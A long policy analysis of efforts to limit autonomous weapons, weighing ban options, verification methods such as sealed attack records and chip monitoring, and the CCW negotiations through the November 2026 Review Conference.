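- Canada led the campaign among governments. In 2020 only 30 states backed a ban on autonomous weapons, and none had taken Canada's role. Support has since grown, but the largest military powers are still resisting.

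The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions also moved faster than the one against autonomous weapons. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that both earlier campaigns left the CCW after one failed attempt there, while the autonomous weapons campaign stayed for two cycles of review conferences over ten years.

An argument from human dignity may suit autonomous weapons better. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, it remains wrong when the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Critics can reply that the victim dies either way, and that a civilian near the target would prefer whichever attacker is more accurate. The argument also doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, so it supports a narrower ban than many campaigners first asked for. Campaigners could also ask states to require human control over every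 attack instead of banning a category of weapon that is hard to define.

Maas concludes from the nuclear experience that organised communities of experts, and not only mass campaigns, can bring about arms control. Expert communities may be more relevant than mass campaigns to nuclear launch procedures, which few people outside government know much about.

### Three proposals

Crootof recommends regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them, because states won't accept a ban and autonomy comes in many degrees. But Scharre and Lamberth's cases suggest that rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances are the most likely to break down in war. A complete ban on a small class of weapons or decisions could avoid both problems. The table applies the factors to one broad ban and two narrower limits.

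| Factor | Ban on all autonomous weapons | Ban on those that target people | Pledge to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Very high, including missile defence | Moderate, and higher under jamming | Low for most governments |
| Perceived horribleness | Varies greatly by weapon | High | Very high |
| Clarity | Depends on a disputed definition | Simple, but most vehicles have people in them | Clear for the launch order, unclear for warnings |
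| Ability to comply | Poor when there are only seconds to react | Fair while the data link works | Good |
| Ability to check | Poor | Poor | Very poor |
| States needed | Dozens | Dozens | Nine |

A ban on all autonomous weapons does worst in these comparisons. It would cover the automatic air defences that dozens of countries rely on when a crew has no time to approve each shot. Of Crootof's eight traits, only the strength of the civil society campaign favoured such a ban, and the others were neutral or counted against it. Negotiators could define autonomy narrowly enough to exclude existing weapons, but states could then continue to let machines choose targets. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests making exceptions for weapons that shoot down missiles and perhaps for those that attack only unmanned submarines. Each exception would make the ban more acceptable but would bring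 it closer to the partial rules that failed in the past.

A ban on weapons that target people would restrict armies less. They could keep automatic defences against missiles, and South Korea's sentry gun shows that some users already prefer to have a person approve fire. The legal case is also stronger because, as Crootof points out, a weapon that attacks people must tell an active fighter from a wounded one, a problem that a gun aimed at missiles largely avoids. Compliance is the main difficulty. An army short of soldiers and facing infantry attacks under heavy jamming would benefit greatly from drones that find people by themselves. It could also claim that it was aiming at the truck and not the driver. The ban looks achievable among states that don't expect such a war, but the states whose participation matters most probably aren't among them.

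The nuclear pledge does best on nearly every factor. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision for themselves. A ten-point plan in Communications of the ACM gives autonomous nuclear launch as its example of something nearly all states would agree to ban. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that an adversary probably could not see whether a state was limiting AI in its nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can measure physical things, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, while AI offers nothing comparable.

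Verification matters less if every government would keep a person in charge regardless of what its rivals did. But a government worried that a surprise attack could kill its leaders has a reason to want automatic retaliation, and its pledge to keep a person in charge would be the hardest to trust.

For the others, the pledge would be easy to keep because it would change little. As with the ban on weapons on the Moon, its success would not be evidence of whether states will give up what they want. Like the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, it would not restrict the software that supports the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to link all American forces, in which AI organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. One of the plan's priorities is to connect nuclear command and communications to the same system. Extending the pledge to software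 that warns of an attack would restrict much more, but governments would have to give up something they value, and their rivals could not see whether they had done so.

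## Verifying a limit on autonomy

A limit on autonomy is hard to verify because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch.

Even an inspector who could read all of a drone's software would learn only what was on it that day. If loading new software takes five minutes per drone, 100 technicians working around the clock could convert 100,000 drones in about three and a half days. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an unmanned weapon can't attack autonomously.

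A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points under the wings. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that already have armed unmanned aircraft, and doubts they will give them up soon.

### Enough access to catch cheating, but not too much

States could remove much of the doubt about compliance by letting rivals inspect whatever they like, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the access inspectors need to detect cheating may also show a rival how to attack. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they can't reach an agreement, even one that would save them both money.

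A much simplified version of their model shows how likely detection has to be. Let p be the probability that inspectors detect a violation, G what a state gains by cheating unnoticed, and L what it loses if they catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from being caught, a detection probability just above 50 percent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the probability must exceed 90 percent. Even if inspectors could achieve this by reading a drone's targeting software, they would also learn which decoys fool the drone and how it copes with jamming. An army that expects to fight the inspectors' country will probably refuse such access. It might let them walk around the hangar, but that would reveal almost nothing about autonomy.

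Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in very different periods. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings support the explanation that he feared for his safety. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide.

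In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of battleships without inspections, which helps explain why the naval powers limited battleships but not aircraft.

During the Cold War, satellites took over monitoring that spies had done earlier. Diplomats call a state's own satellites and other sensors its national technical means. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved enough to count missile silos. The ABM Treaty's radar limits also relied on satellites for verification. These methods don't help much with small drones, because even a satellite that can distinguish objects 30 cm apart shows a small quadcopter as roughly one pixel.

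The trade-off can ease if negotiators find a narrower kind of inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed more limited inspections, with a sensor at one factory's exit to show whether a departing missile was of a banned type. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can also create openings for arms control, and that states which expect to be deceived may then risk an agreement with intensive verification.

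### Why drones are a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two properties of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to look more closely. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because inspecting a widely used one exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

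Military nuclear facilities are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but they are rare and isolated, so states can admit inspectors without revealing much about the rest of their forces. Warships are common but easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the worst combination for arms control, a technology that is both widely used and hard to distinguish from its civilian counterpart. They include drones from 2006 onwards in this category, along with cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and post-1970 space technology.

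Limits on anti-satellite weapons are hard to verify because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed such limits three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but American officials feared what inspectors would learn about their other satellites.

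Only five of the study's 29 cases are in the dead zone, and the researchers classified them knowing how the negotiations had turned out. Their warning that controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles is therefore stronger than their evidence. In one respect, though, a limit on autonomy is even harder to verify than their scheme suggests. They ask whether an observer can tell a military drone from a civilian one, but an inspector of autonomous weapons may know that a drone is military and still not know whether it is legal.

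Scharre and Lamberth describe four ways around the problem: inspecting software, limiting visible features, regulating behaviour and controlling computing hardware.

### Inspecting software

The best precedents for intrusive inspection come from nuclear arms control. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a method that did not reveal the warheads' design.

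Autonomy has no such signature, so inspectors would have to examine the program itself. Much of a modern recognition program consists of millions of learned numbers, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the methods for interpreting them are not yet good enough to convince experts in general.

Scharre and Lamberth hope that future techniques will let inspectors verify what a program does without seeing its secrets. Continuous monitoring could detect any later change. Alternatively, engineers could build the limit into the hardware, for example with a circuit that blocks the warhead's fuse until an approval arrives by radio. Inspectors could check the circuit on a few drones, but they would need to know that the rest had the same one and that nobody had bypassed it with a wire.

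### Limiting visible features

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) capped the tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. It defined a tank by features that inspectors could measure, including a weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 mm. States also exchanged photographs of each type. Inspectors visited bases to check the numbers, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the treaty restricted when and where they could go, to protect other secrets.

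The agreement lasted beyond the Cold War but broke down as relations with Russia worsened. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists it among the abandoned treaties that had stabilised competition between East and West. It failed for political reasons, and it is still good evidence that rivals can count and measure each other's weapons.

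For drones, this approach would limit size, range or payload and ignore the software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, since a ban on only the "smart" ones would be hard to verify. The broader ban would be simple to verify, but it would also cover piloted drones.

The number of drones is another obstacle to verification. The CFE Treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, while *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones. Soldiers can also arm a commercial quadcopter in minutes. Limits on visible features look more realistic for large unmanned aircraft and ships, which are expensive, few in number and slow to build.

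### Regulating behaviour

States can also regulate what a machine does rather than how it works. The attempts to stop the bombing of cities took this approach, and so do proposals for safe distances between unmanned ships. Vaynman and Volpe recommend it for technologies in the dead zone. Its main disadvantage is that nobody can respond until after a violation, when people may already be dead.

A rule about distance is easy to monitor, but a rule that a person must choose each target is not. Observers would have to infer from an attack whether anyone had been in control. Kallenborn suggests several clues:

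- **Speed.** A weapon that fires 50 milliseconds after a target appears can't have waited for a person. An army could add a two-second pause to hide this. That would ruin a missile defence but would hardly matter to a drone hunting trucks.
- **Numbers.** Hundreds of drones that attack separate targets within a minute would need dozens of operators, but an observer can't see how many there were. Drones on routes programmed in advance could also look like a swarm.
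- **Wreckage.** A drone with no means of receiving commands was almost certainly flying alone. Kallenborn also thinks that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy. This seems too optimistic now that some Russian drones select targets with hobbyist computers.

Radio signals may offer another clue. A piloted drone normally sends video back to its operator by radio, so an attack without any transmission suggests autonomy. But a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable sends no radio signal either, and the same may be true of a drone following a target its pilot marked earlier. Such evidence is most useful when combined, and it will more often support a suspicion than prove a violation.

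### Controlling computing hardware

Advanced chips come from a small number of factories that depend on a few suppliers, so states can restrict access to the chips. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of the United States cutting off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan in 2020, which it could do because the factories used American equipment.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for using chips to check an agreement. The plan combines six layers of evidence. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips would record what they run, separate devices would intercept the data passing between chips, and others would measure the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to reveal cheating even if others fail.

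The plan covers AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It could apply to a large model that plans attacks for a whole army, but not to a drone that recognises trucks with a $100 computer. Chip controls are therefore better suited to decision-support systems at headquarters than to most autonomous weapons.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers moving similar technology into the drones themselves. A secure device next to the drone's AI chip would check whether the software followed agreed rules. The paper warns that a state could switch off the checks at any moment, though its rival could then do the same. It also leaves open whether engineers can translate arms control commitments into rules that a device can check. A device could confirm that an approval arrived before the weapon fired, but not that the person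 who sent it understood what they were approving.

### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann assume that nobody can prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They propose checking after an attack whether a person controlled it. The owner of the weapon would keep a detailed recording, and an international treaty body would hold a code that reveals any later tampering.

The code is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. With a common type that is 256 bits long, a forger would need around 10^77 attempts to find another file that matches. The scheme would work roughly like this:

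1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. The control console records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device at the console calculates a hash of this recording and adds the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because everyone would know how it works.
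3. A similar device on the weapon notes when it fires and calculates a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The console sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it. This shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes and times. The recordings stay with the army.
6. Months later, the treaty body selects some attacks, either at random or because of a suspicion, and asks for the recordings.
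7. It calculates the hashes again. If they match the stored ones, nobody has altered the recordings. The time of the order must also come before the time of firing.

This eases the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival that stole the whole database of hashes would learn almost nothing about the army's tactics. The army has to disclose recordings only for the attacks the treaty body picks, and only after a delay. Altmann expects the delay to last months, and probably not much longer than a year. That may be too short in a long war. In the fifth year of the war in Ukraine, a year-old video could still show an enemy how well a drone's camera works.

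The clocks that record the order and the firing must also agree. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose more than a second a day, while an order may reach a weapon in a fraction of a second. Unless the clocks are corrected often, even an unaltered record could show the weapon firing before anyone gave the order. Many devices correct their clocks using satellite navigation signals, which armies now routinely jam.

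### What 60 checks can find

The treaty body would not need to examine every attack. If a share f of the recorded attacks breaks the rule and it checks n at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of attacks break the rule, 60 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one violation. That chance is about the same whether there are 10,000 attacks or a million. If only 1 percent of attacks break the rule, 60 checks have a 45 percent chance of finding a violation, and reaching 95 percent takes about 300 checks.

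Recordings can be missing or damaged for innocent reasons. If 2 percent are, 60 checks have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one, so the parties would have to agree beforehand how many bad recordings justify an accusation.

The calculation also assumes that the records include every attack and describe each one accurately. An army that wants to cheat will try to leave attacks out or falsify the records.

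Suppose an army records 10,000 piloted drone attacks and leaves out 2,000 autonomous ones. No number of checks on the 10,000 will find a violation. The treaty body would need a separate list, perhaps from the side under attack. If it picked 60 attacks at random from a complete list of all 12,000, about ten would be missing from the army's records. The army could reply that the enemy had invented those attacks or mistaken shells for drones.

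A hash proves that nobody has changed a recording of an operator's approval since the device sealed it, but it can't prove that the approval wasn't staged. A program could select the target and send the order through the console while the operator sits there with both hands on the controls.

Most small attack drones explode on impact, which would destroy their glass boxes. Altmann suggests that the drone should send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station should calculate both hashes. But jamming often cuts the link at that point. If no device on the weapon survives, both records also come from equipment the army controls.

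An operator who approves every target the software suggests still produces a valid record. Automation bias makes this likely even if nobody intends to cheat. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and operators to confirm an attack by a clear physical action. The recordings could help enforce this by showing how long each operator looked at the target. If operators in 60 recordings typically looked for two seconds, the treaty body would have good reason to doubt that they were really deciding.

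Even with these gaps, the scheme could help a government prove its innocence if a rival falsely accused it of an autonomous attack. The government could produce a recording that it can't have edited afterwards. Altmann thinks the scheme could begin without a treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. It is much weaker against a government determined to cheat.

### What inspectors have achieved with chemical and biological weapons

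Chemical weapons have one of the strongest inspection systems in arms control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that states declare under the 1993 convention. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared.

The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that any member can request an inspection of any place under another member's control, and that the inspection must go ahead without delay. Yet none has ever taken place, as Baker and colleagues note, even though governments have accused one another of cheating since the convention's early years. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will seem innocent.

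Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but in April 2018 a gas attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France responded with missile strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

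The OPCW had long suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but much of the proof came only after President Assad's fall in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) describes a visit to one undeclared location that the old regime's chemical weapons experts had disclosed. In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions and thousands of pages of documents. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

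Inspectors needed a new government and help from insiders even to find bombs. Software would be easier to hide, and a retreating army could delete it in seconds. The people who wrote and tested it would still know about it, however. If 200 people know of a secret autonomous mode and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. With only 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. The 1 percent is a guess, and people in a dictatorship or at war may be far more afraid to talk. But Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to keep to a small group.

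The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors. Members can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. All members are also meant to exchange annual reports on matters such as unusual outbreaks of disease. Arms Control Law's *Biological weapons* calls this a passive process, and notes that many governments can't afford to translate the reports or analyse them in depth. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

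Most states nevertheless seem to have obeyed the ban on biological weapons, probably because such weapons are hard to control and few armies want them. Drones that find their own targets are in much greater demand, so a ban on them could not rely as much on voluntary compliance.

### Which methods have had a real test

States have decades of experience with some of these methods, while others exist mainly on paper:

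| Method | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other national means | Routine use since the 1970s for missiles and large radars |
| Counting and measuring weapons | Regular inspections under the CFE Treaty |
| Sensors that identify a banned missile | Used under the INF Treaty |
| Challenge inspections | A trial in the United States by August 2001, but no real case |
| Examining captured drones | Investigators often trace parts, but can rarely show who chose a target |
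| Sealed records of attacks | Hashes are in everyday use, but the scheme as a whole still needs development and testing |
| Monitoring AI chips | Some security features are common, but many of the proposed tools don't exist yet |

The verification methods with the longest record are for objects that are large, slow to build or physically distinctive. Methods designed to show who controlled an attack have had the least testing. Altmann and Gubrud proposed sealed records for this purpose in 2013, and in 2024 Altmann was still calling for engineers to build the recording devices and for researchers to study how an army might cheat.

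States could test whether inspectors can detect when software chose a target without first agreeing on a treaty. Altmann uses as a model the exercises in which Britain and Norway practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead. For drones, one team could carry out 200 attacks on a test range, secretly let software choose the target in 20 of them, and fake the records as well as it can. A second team would then try to identify the 20. Repeating the exercise under jamming, with drones that explode on impact, would give diplomats a measured detection rate to negotiate over.

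## Negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. Any party can block a decision there, so the texts they adopt show what the most reluctant parties will accept. Votes in the UN General Assembly in New York are better evidence of what most states want, but its resolutions on these weapons are not legally binding.

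### From expert meetings to an agreed text

In November 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, from 2014 to 2016, after which the parties set up a formal expert group. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which prohibit nothing but state, among other things, that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a campaigners' account of one early round of talks, reports that both countries objected to naming human control as a critical issue.

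Negotiations moved slowly after that. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. But on 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for an instrument, as its chair later told a UN preparatory meeting. The group left the instrument's legal status open.

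The General Assembly, which decides by vote, has gone further. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General to report on states' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Support had grown since 2023, but the United States, one of the states that matter most, had voted for the 2023 resolution and now opposed this one.

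### The two-tier approach

Many governments now favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, points out that earlier agreements used this structure. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, bans those weapons and requires states to take precautions when using other lasers.

Past prohibitions have targeted a weapon's physical features, its functions, its effects or the way armies use it. Bruun thinks functions are the most relevant for autonomy. In a two-tier set of rules, the first tier might forbid any function that prevents users from exercising the necessary control over targeting, whatever machine performs it. The second would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack, and require training. These rules would probably prohibit a drone that searches a town for people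 to attack and cannot be recalled, but might allow one that searches 50 square kilometres of sea for warships for an hour.

States agree on this structure more than on what it should contain. If they can agree to prohibit only a few weapons that no state wants, most of the restrictions will have to come from the second tier, and rules of that kind broke down for submarines and bombers.

### What states want, and why

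Supporters of a binding treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, Jurist reports. They also think time is short. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", Brazil's ambassador said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. A treaty would restrict these seven less than the leading drone makers, but some countries with large arms industries also support them. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, lists France, Germany and Italy among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October.

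Russia holds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and argued in a 2024 paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States would mostly let each state set its own controls in line with the laws of war, and prefers voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Their best argument is that the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions apply whatever the technology, whereas a special treaty can become outdated, as the 1907 rules on contact mines did. But Bruun notes that nobody has settled what "feasible precautions" require of someone using an autonomous weapon. Two armies could both accept the law and disagree about whether a drone may search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours.

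India wants a definition first, because states otherwise can't know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine reply that autonomy is a capability armies can add to existing weapons, and that the technology is still changing. The definition in the September text weakens India's objection, but a definition everyone accepts may not be a good one. Reaching Critical Will quoted Austria in 2025 as warning that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries". The United States was confident that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

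China's position is further from the treaty supporters' than it sounds. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China defines these weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody can oversee or stop, and in a 2022 working paper it added that the "unacceptable" kind is also indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they can't stop, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little. China has also said it would support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, which leaves the timing to China. It abstained on the 2023 resolution and was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

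### The Review Conference of November 2026

The seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

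Most CCW parties probably wanted a treaty, but the numbers in circulation measured different things:

| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 50 | A strict negotiating mandate (October) |
| More than 70, of which 66 were CCW parties | Moving to negotiations based on the expert group's text (August) |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one (November) |
| 163 | A resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" (October) |

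The August count of 66, from Stop Killer Robots (2026), is just over half of the 128 CCW parties. The campaign's November headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than Jurist's description of the same 98, which includes states that were only open to negotiating. If all 98 were CCW parties, they would make up 77 percent of the total. The 163 votes are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary.

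The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over whether observers could speak. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes the disruption. Later in the week the argument moved to the wording of the mandate. Løvold gives this sequence for the drafts:

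| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
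| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, is the only detailed source for what happened behind closed doors. Other accounts confirm that the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. Responsibility for this outcome is less clear. Several reports single out Russia for the final refusals, and Løvold repeats a corridor rumour that Russia's delegation said it lacked instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The American preference for voluntary rules is well documented, but the evidence that American diplomats weakened the drafts that week comes mainly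 from campaigners.

Campaigners called the mandate watered down, while the conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". Official UN records of the 2021 mandate and UN records of the 2023 one allow a comparison:

- 2021: "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures"
- 2023: "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument"
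- 2026: "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

The expert group's task has therefore grown from possible measures to a whole instrument, which is progress on paper. A mandate can lead to a treaty without the word "negotiate", so the loss of that word is less damaging than campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The loss of the word "protocol" matters more, because without it Russia or the United States can take part in all the drafting and still refuse a binding result in 2028.

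### American rules and political pledges

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, regulates them without banning them. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

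The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so a gun like the Phalanx needs no special review. A drone that searches for trucks by itself would need a review but could pass it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent, which is when the pressure to skip testing is likely to be greatest. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally.

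In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states promise legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so its scope is broader than that of the Geneva text. It has no means of enforcement, and its commitments can weaken quickly, as happened when the revised version of November 2023 dropped the original call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

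### Limits set by suppliers

According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, autonomous weapons were at the centre of public attention a few weeks before the expert group's March 2026 session. The cause was a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude the armed forces were using. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

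OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. It said the agreement also protected human responsibility for the use of force, but the wording it published ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so that limit adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

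Anthropic's refusal was real and costly restraint by one supplier, but there is little sign that it limited the Pentagon, which had another supplier within hours. The refusal also did not cover recommending targets for people to approve, and Claude was reportedly part of the Maven system during the first strikes on Iran, a day after Trump's order. Suppliers have even less influence over small drones. Those in Ukraine that recognise vehicles run on hobbyist computers, and no single company can withhold the software.

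### Three ways forward

States can continue in the CCW, start talks under the General Assembly, or write a treaty among those willing to join, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions.

| Path | How states decide | What it would probably leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus | Police use, targeting software that needs human approval, and any use that a major power insists on keeping |
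| General Assembly | Majority vote | Weapons of the powers that refuse to join |
| Willing states | Rules chosen by the participants | The same powers, and perhaps allies that don't want to break with them |

The CCW's advantage is that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to it. Its weakness is that all 128 parties must accept a text. If each independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 28 percent (0.99^128). In practice, most objections come from a few known states, so the outcome depends almost entirely on them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. That statement omits a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, though the protocol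 deals mostly with clearing them after the fighting ends.

Talks in the General Assembly could include the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW and cover policing and human rights as well as war. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, shows how this might work. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. China joined in 2020, so adopting a treaty by vote does not always keep a hesitant power out permanently. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

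A treaty among willing states could have the clearest rules, such as a complete ban on weapons that select people as targets, but it would cover the fewest countries. France, Germany and Italy asked for negotiations inside the CCW, where the United States would have taken part, and they might not join a treaty that excludes it. Countries on Russia's border, several of which have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, have an even stronger reason to stay out.

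States that want a treaty can try another forum before 2028. An Assembly vote in 2027 to start separate talks would pressure the expert group while it is still drafting. It would also give Russia an argument for abandoning the CCW talks, and some supporters of a treaty may prefer to let those talks fail first.
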